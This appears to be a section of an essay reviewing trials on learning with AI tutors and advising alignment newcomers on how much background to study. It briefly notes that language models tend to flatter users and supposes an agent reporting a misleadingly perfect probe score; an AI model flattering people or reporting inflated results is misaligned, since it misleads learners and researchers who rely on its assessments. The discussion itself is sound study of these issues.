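The most useful trial for judging whole courses is *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). It covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, in subjects including probability, optimisation and machine learning. Instructors designed their own AI tools, and the researchers randomly assigned some classes to start using them a term before the others. Most instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before they got an answer. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the analysis. The confidence intervals start just above zero, and the trial can't show which tools worked.

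Few trials follow people for as long as a researcher needs to remember what they learn. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) found that evidence on transfer and delayed retention is much more limited than evidence on the quality of the tutoring. In one trial that Fan describes, 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying, and those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

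### Answers, hints and explanations

Contractor and Reyes read students' conversations with ChatGPT to see who had asked for explanations and who had asked for text. Students who used it only for writing produced essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. A week later, on a test where they wrote alone, they had lost this advantage, while students who had used it only for explanations were still about a quarter of a standard deviation ahead. Only 9% of the AI users, probably about seven people, had used it only for writing, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

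*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-5. Participants solved fraction problems, and some of the participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these and the others 74%, but the comparison was unfair because the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the first part, and weak participants with AI could pass that part by copying answers. A second experiment fixed this with a separate pretest, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the others 77%.

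In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, which makes differences in ability a less likely explanation. But Liu and colleagues paid everyone a flat fee and told them that wrong answers carried no penalty, so participants had less reason to keep trying than somebody who wants to become a researcher.

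Experiments that randomly steer people towards one way of using the same AI tool are better evidence, because people don't choose their own group. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four, methods such as withholding answers or requiring notes raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. Scores didn't improve in the other two, including one where written guidance stopped some students from pasting in questions.

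More effort isn't always better, though. Fan also describes a semester-long trial of AI feedback with 329 students. The odds that students revised their work were about three times as high when the feedback told them what to change as when it only asked them to reflect. A beginner who tells a model never to give answers may stay stuck.

### Nanda's advice on language models

Nanda's plan includes advice on studying with language models. He tells learners to give the model the paper or source code they are asking about, which makes its answers far more useful. He also recommends an exercise for checking that they understand the main interpretability techniques:

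1. Give the model a review article that covers the techniques.
2. Explain one technique in writing and ask for feedback.
3. Correct the explanation and repeat until everything is right.

Models tend to flatter, so he suggests that learners pretend someone else wrote their explanation, say that it seems wrong, and ask for help giving that person direct but constructive feedback.

Nobody has tested Nanda's exercise itself, but it fits the trials well. The learner does the thinking before the model responds, as most of Li and colleagues' instructors required. If the learner closes the article first, the exercise is also retrieval practice followed by a full explanation, which Pan and Rickard found was associated with better transfer.

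A good critic should object if the newcomer writes that an accurate probe shows that the language model uses the information the probe detects. However, telling an AI critic that an explanation seems wrong may lead it to find fault with a correct one. The newcomer can guard against this by asking which passage in the article contradicts the explanation, then reading that passage.

Nanda also recommends asking for summaries when skimming papers. This is sensible for deciding what to read, but riskier for the few papers a learner needs to know well, because the learner then skips some of the work of finding the main idea.

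Learners may also find it hard to avoid using the assistant. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about 35% of the people who had agreed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Practising on paper, away from the computer, is probably easier than resisting an open chat window.

### What people still need to understand

All these trials measure success by what people can do without AI. A researcher who will always have AI might reasonably ask why that matters.

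Recent mathematics makes this a serious question. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem by publishing a method for finding one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), on a related problem, describes a more even division of labour, in which the researchers developed the ideas in discussions with GPT-6 Astra, then checked for themselves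 that the results were correct and original.

Other scientists report a similar shift towards checking. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Many also wanted better ways to verify AI output. The figures are the scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells AI models, co-wrote the report.

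### The case for less background study

A model can explain a missing prerequisite as soon as it blocks progress, so backchaining takes less time. In the invented comparison of the two orders of study, starting with foundations took less time overall from the tenth paper onward. If AI cut every figure by a third, this would still be true, because both totals would shrink by the same proportion. But if AI only cut the backchainer's later papers from 15 hours each to ten, starting with foundations wouldn't take less time overall until paper 19.

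AI can do some of the checking too. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on finding the shortest routes through a network, comes with files for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Someone can use a theorem checked this way without being able to find every gap in a proof themselves. Similarly, a newcomer can ask a coding agent to reproduce the linear-probe paper and use the time saved to work on a new question.

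People with little background can also benefit from AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less-educated adults who had used AI for a task did modestly better on follow-up questions after losing access to it. The questions were about the same task and came right after it, so this is weak evidence of a lasting skill.

### The case for more

*Verified, not generated* (2026) uses the term "judgement burden" for the expertise people need to tell good AI output from bad. When experts had already checked the AI-written study materials for a university course, the weakest students gained the most. Without such checking, the user's own knowledge may matter more. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment with patent lawyers in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones.

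Khanna, Putterman and Song could simplify the algorithm because they already understood the field. Their paper shows that experts can do excellent work with an AI's ideas, but it doesn't show how much of that expertise the work required.

A Lean proof guarantees that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions capture the intended idea. If someone defines a conservative AI system badly, a model can write valid proofs about something other than what they meant.

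Experiments have the same weakness. An agent might write the newcomer's probe in minutes and report a perfect score on the training data, but the newcomer would still have to know enough to distrust that score. A good model may well raise the problem unprompted. But alignment researchers often want to find out whether a model is reliable, and if they leave all the checking to that model, they assume some of the reliability they are trying to test.

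Studying less is easiest to justify for work that a machine can check, such as writing code to a clear specification or filling in the steps of a proof. The strongest reasons to study more are that researchers need to decide what to prove or measure and notice when a result is suspiciously good. A learner could therefore spend less time on long calculations and more on predicting results, testing definitions on small examples and finding mistakes in AI-written analyses. No trial has yet compared this approach with an ordinary course, and Shen and Tamkin's debugging results suggest that people may need to write some code themselves to become good at finding faults in it.
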